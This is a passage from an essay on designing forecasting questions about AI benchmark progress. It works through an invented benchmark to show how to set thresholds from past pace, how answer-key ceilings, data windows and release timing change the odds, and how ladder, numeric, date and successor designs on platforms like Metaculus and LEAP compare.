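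To turn the range into probabilities, the writer has to decide how likely the extremes are. Suppose the pace has a 10% chance of being less than half the recent one and a 10% chance of being more than double it, with a bell curve in between (on a scale where halving and doubling are equal distances). The chance of reaching 70% is then 53% within one year and 98% within three.

Past benchmarks don't support a narrower range. On MMLU, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath Tier 4, the later pace stayed between half and double the earlier one. On MATH, it fell to about a quarter of the earlier pace after Minerva. Four cases are too few to estimate the probability of a miss precisely, but one miss in four is a higher rate than this range allows for.

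All of this depends on the 30% still being right when the question opens. Metaculus' volunteer moderators typically review a question within a week or two, and at 1.8 logits a year, two weeks adds only about one and a half points. A new model released during the review could change the score much more. If one scored 50%, the score would reach 70% in under six months at the same rate. Metaculus allows changes while a question is listed as "upcoming", so the writer should check the record again just before it opens.

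The starting figure should also use the same unit and method as the result. AI Digest's survey asked for AI companies' annualised revenue, which some people could have mistaken for total revenue for the year. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly used the annualised figure, two used the full-year figure and the other 22 were vague. But the survey gave current revenue in annualised form, so a respondent who multiplied it by an expected growth rate got an answer in the right unit anyway.

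### Allowing for a ceiling

Suppose reviewers check 100 of the 400 tasks and find that 8 have wrong answer keys. The best estimate of the ceiling is 92%, so the writer divides each score by 0.92 before converting it to logits. The scores of 15% and 30% become 16.3% and 32.6%, and the pace is still about 1.8 logits a year. After a year at that pace, the scaled score is 75%, or 69% on the original scale. Half the pace gives 50% on the original scale, and double the pace gives 87%.

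The table shows what the ceiling does to five possible thresholds, with the same assumptions about the pace.

| Threshold | Months to reach it (double pace to half pace) | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 (3–12) | 90% | over 99% |
| 60% | 9 (4–18) | 71% | over 99% |
| 70% | 12 (6–25) | 47% | 98% |
| 80% | 17 (9–35) | 25% | 91% |
| 90% | 30 (15–60) | 5% | 63% |

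The ceiling hardly affects the 70% threshold, but it delays the 90% threshold by about nine months. Only the 90% threshold leaves much uncertainty over three years, and it may be unreachable. A sample with 8 faulty tasks out of 100 is consistent with a fault rate of about 4% to 15% across the whole benchmark, so the ceiling could be as low as 85%. In that case, no system could legitimately reach 90%. The outcome of a three-year question about this benchmark would therefore depend mostly on how many of its tasks are faulty.

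If no answers have leaked, the share of tasks that at least one system has solved is a rough minimum for the benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI used this share for SWE-bench Verified. It is of little use on a new benchmark, where models have solved so few tasks that the share could be far below the ceiling.

Forecasters also need to see the maximum possible score. AI Digest's survey listed the maximum for each of RE-Bench's seven tasks, from 1.25 to 2.53, in a section of extra information. Epoch AI suspects that the respondents who forecast an impossibly high average hadn't considered the maximum. Printing it next to the box where people enter their forecasts would be safer.

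Thresholds also shouldn't be so close together that luck decides which ones a system passes. Under the formula that Akhtar and colleagues use to compare models, with 400 tasks and no adjustment for test size, two scores in the range of about 60% to 70% must be at least 6.6 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Spacing thresholds ten points apart is therefore reasonable, but five points is too close.

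### How much past data to use

The pace depends on which past scores the writer includes. Suppose the invented benchmark's score was 10% a year ago, 15% six months ago and 30% now. After scaling for the ceiling, the pace was 1.8 logits a year over the past six months but only 1.4 over the whole year. The predicted score a year from now is 69% at the six-month pace and 60% at the full-year pace.

A short window picks up an acceleration sooner, but a single model can distort the measured pace. Suppose one model released last week accounted for 12 of the last 15 percentage points gained. A writer who measured the pace just before its release would have seen a rise from 15% to 18%, or about 0.4 logits a year, which is a quarter of the pace measured a week later.

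A recent jump can be hard to interpret. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. But the measurement behind the sharp rise was unreliable, so a forecaster has to decide whether to include a rise that may be a real acceleration or only measurement error.

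A small disagreement about the recent pace of progress matters much more when a question's deadline is distant. At the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time for task length was 4 months, while a colleague's was 4.5. The colleague gave slightly more weight to the possibility that progress would slow towards the older trend. After one year, the two rates give task lengths 8 and 6.3 times today's. After three years, they give 512 and 256 times today's.

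A question writer can reasonably start with a window that includes at least three or four record-setting models, then measure the pace again over a window twice as long. The range of rates should cover both results. In the example, half to double the recent pace is 0.9 to 3.6 logits a year, which includes the longer window's 1.4. Using only the average of the two rates would be riskier, as Todd's low forecasts showed.

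If a benchmark is too new to have its own history, the writer can use the rate of gain on similar benchmarks, but the range should be much wider, because first-year gains on earlier benchmarks have run from almost nothing to nearly five logits.

### What can happen before the deadline

A frontier score rises only when someone tests a better model. Since early 2024, a model has typically held the lead in the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks. If new leaders arrived at random at that average rate, more than half of one-month periods and about one in six three-month periods would pass without one. A question with a very short deadline is therefore mostly about release dates.

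Release dates can matter for longer questions too. Suppose developers have announced new models for month 11 and month 13 of the invented example. If the deadline is the end of month 12, the answer could depend on whether the later model comes out a few weeks early. Moving the deadline to month 14 gives evaluators time to test both. The chance of reaching the 70% threshold also rises, from 47% to 59%, but the answer is still quite uncertain.

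Questions should stay open long enough for forecasters to respond to these releases. Metaculus used to suggest that a question stop taking forecasts between a half and two thirds of the way to its resolution date, because of how its scoring worked. On a one-year question, that would have shut forecasters out after six to eight months. Metaculus has since changed its scoring and now recommends that questions about whether an event will happen close shortly before they resolve.

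The benchmark may also change, and LEAP's question about FrontierMath, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce in full, includes rules for several ways this could happen. If nobody has published a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models have passed 90% and evaluators have lost interest, the organisers will settle the question with at least three outside experts. If leaked problems have substantially raised a score, the organisers can adjust or disqualify it.

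Not every platform can use such rules. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so its questions can't rely on hiring a contractor to run new models on an old set of problems. A simpler rule would be to use the last score published before the problems changed, although that score could be badly out of date.

The writer also has to decide whether the question is about a published number or the ability behind it. Under Metaculus' checklist for approving questions, a question that names a source is by default about the true answer, not whatever the source reports. A faulty answer key can make a benchmark's reported score differ from the true one by many points, so a writer who means the official score should state that in the question.

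People can read even a precisely worded question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, even though the organisers had vetted it extensively. Asking a few people before launch to explain what would count as a "yes" might catch some of these problems.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

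A single threshold is easy to understand, but there are several other ways to ask about the same benchmark.

| Design | Question about the invented benchmark | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of thresholds | Will the best score reach 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% within a year? | When the pace is very uncertain |
| Numeric | What will the best score be in a year? | When scores will probably stay well below the ceiling |
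| Date | When will any system reach 70%? | When the timing matters more than the score |
| Short and repeated | What will the best score be at the end of this quarter? | When forecasters need quick feedback |
| Successor rule | When a system reaches 70%, what harder question should open? | When staff can watch for new records |
| Index or task length | How far above today's best model will the best model be in three years? | When the deadline is years away |

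#### Ladders

With the probabilities from the earlier table, the five thresholds provide about 2.4 bits of information on average, compared with at most one bit for a single yes/no question. A ladder of thresholds also remains useful after an unexpected result. If a new model scored 75% in the second month, forecasters could still disagree about the 80% and 90% thresholds.

The main drawback of a ladder of thresholds is that it takes more of forecasters' time, or more of traders' money on a prediction market. The median expert already spends 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, and a ladder of five thresholds requires five answers instead of one. The answers also depend on each other, because one strong model could pass every threshold at once. A platform should therefore count the whole ladder as one question when it ranks forecasters.

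A ladder can use tasks instead of scores. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted at several levels of confidence what AI wouldn't manage that year. One prediction was that AI wouldn't play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. In August she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this already seemed wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game in May after about 112,000 steps, and another Claude model had finished a different one in about 50 hours. Tasks like this have no percentage ceiling, but someone has to judge what a typical ten-year-old can do.

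#### Numeric and date questions

A numeric question doesn't need a threshold. LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and scores each one separately. For the 25th percentile, the penalty for an estimate that is a point too high is three times the penalty for one that is a point too low, and the reverse is true for the 75th. If the result is 69%, a 25th percentile of 73% gets a penalty of 3 points, and one of 65% gets a penalty of 1. This scoring rewards forecasters for reporting the percentiles they believe.

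Three percentiles give little information about the extremes, however. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to estimate the other percentiles and warn that the results are less reliable below the 25th and above the 75th. This is a drawback for benchmarks, where the largest surprises have been well outside the middle half of the forecasts.

On platforms where forecasters draw a distribution, the writer has to choose its range. Metaculus advises writers to cover most possible outcomes, to leave an end open if there is even a small chance the result will fall outside it, and to make the range no wider than necessary. For the invented benchmark, the range should run up to 100%, because the estimated ceiling of 92% might be wrong. The lower end should be open, because a correction to the tasks could push the record below 30%.

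Numeric questions fail when the answers bunch together at the ceiling. In three years, the invented benchmark's score would be 81% if the recent pace of progress halved, 91% if it held and 92% if it doubled. A forecaster who expects the pace to double and one who expects no change would give answers only about three tasks apart out of 400, and the better score would probably come from a better guess about the answer key. One year ahead, the two forecasters would differ by 18 points.

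A date question distinguishes between them, because the first would expect a score of 70% in 6 months and the second in 12, however close the later scores are. But a date question can stay open for years, and it may never resolve if researchers abandon the benchmark before any system reaches the threshold.

#### Short questions and successors

With a three-month deadline, the top score on the invented benchmark would probably be between 35% and 50%, and the next question would start from the new record. A forecaster could answer four questions in a year and learn from each result. However, these questions would give little information about what AI will be able to do in 2030, and someone would have to write and resolve them all.

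LEAP compromises by repeating some questions once a year and using one-off questions for new models and benchmarks. Asking the same people again also distinguishes a real change of opinion from a change in who answered. Nine months after first asking about AI's impact on society by 2040, LEAP repeated the question, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average answer rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, on a scale that goes up to 10.

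Automation can reduce the work. Epoch AI says that ForecastBench generates some of its questions from databases and collects new questions and results every night. A similar system could work for benchmarks with a machine-readable leaderboard, although it might not detect changes to the tasks.

A successor rule opens a new question only when one is needed. The new question should usually be about a harder benchmark, with its threshold calculated from scratch, because raising the threshold on the same benchmark often won't help for long. If the invented benchmark reached 70% in six months, its score would be rising at about double the recent pace and would reach 85% only four months later.

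A question should also stand on its own. Metaculus' checklist advises against questions whose resolution depends on another Metaculus question, because readers may overlook details in the linked question's rules. Even copying those rules in full is better, since it gives forecasters another chance to notice an ambiguity.

#### Measures for distant deadlines

For deadlines several years away, the writer needs a measure that won't saturate before then. Averaging several benchmarks isn't enough, because an average of percentages can't go above 100% and saturates when its parts do. For example, one LEAP question is about the average score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2. The latest records given above for these four, which come from different models and dates, average about 89%.

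An index that adjusts for difficulty can keep rising as harder benchmarks are added. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by about 15 points a year, it will gain about 45 points in three years, compared with 22 or 23 at half that pace and 90 at double. These forecasts stay far apart even for distant deadlines. But adding new data can change the scores of old models, so it would be safer to ask how many points the best model will be above a named older one, with both scores taken from the same edition of the index.

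Task length has no fixed maximum either, and it is easier to explain. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. But someone has to build tasks long enough to measure future models. The 80% time horizon measured in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would reach nearly 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks, in three years. Timing human experts on many tasks of that length would be slow and expensive.

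Forecasters can also combine several measures. A model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally used METR's task lengths to predict when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. The update adds data on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work, both of which would still be informative if the task-length measure stopped working.

#### Has any design improved forecasts?

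No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned forecasters to different forms of the same benchmark question, so the best evidence comes from unplanned comparisons. Metaculus' numeric question about FrontierMath remained useful after the o3 announcement, while Manifold's market with fixed ranges did not. This supports using numeric questions, but it is only one case.

AI Digest ran another accidental test when it changed the starting scores. People who answered after the change made more accurate forecasts on FrontierMath, but they had also heard about o3, so the new starting score may have had little effect. Ranking the two groups separately, as the AI Futures Project did for its staff, makes the comparison between forecasters fairer but doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

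Most of the advice in this section therefore rests on arithmetic and on known failures. A platform that already has hundreds of forecasters could easily run an experiment. It could randomly assign each forecaster a single threshold, a ladder of thresholds or a numeric question, then compare the probabilities their answers imply for the same event.

### Does a trend-based threshold build the trend into the question?

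One objection to calculating a threshold from past progress is that it tells forecasters what to expect. If people know that the writer chose a 70% threshold because the trend makes it about an even bet, many may simply answer 50%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in LEAP, where giving everyone the same background and starting data makes their forecasts less independent and can weaken the advantage of asking a crowd.

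Any threshold implies an expected pace to some degree. Even a round number just above the current score does, and the pace it implies is usually slow. A forecaster who expects a breakthrough can still say 90%, but the danger is that forecasters will defer to the writer's calculation. A platform could test for this by showing the past scores to only half of the forecasters. If the two groups gave different forecasts, it could later check which group was more accurate.

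Trend-based thresholds also make it easier to see whether progress has sped up. Suppose a writer sets thresholds on ten benchmarks so that, at the current pace, systems have an even chance of reaching each one by the deadline. If the benchmarks were independent, systems would reach eight or more of the thresholds only about 5% of the time at that pace. Real benchmarks aren't independent, so reaching eight would be weaker evidence of a speed-up, but if the thresholds were all too low, reaching them would be very little evidence.

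The objection is strongest when a new method breaks the trend, as happened with o3 on FrontierMath. The writer can prepare for this by including thresholds that the trend makes unlikely. On the invented benchmark, a threshold of 85% has about a 15% chance of being reached within a year and would still be worth forecasting after most surprises. A threshold of 90% has only a 5% chance and may be above the ceiling.
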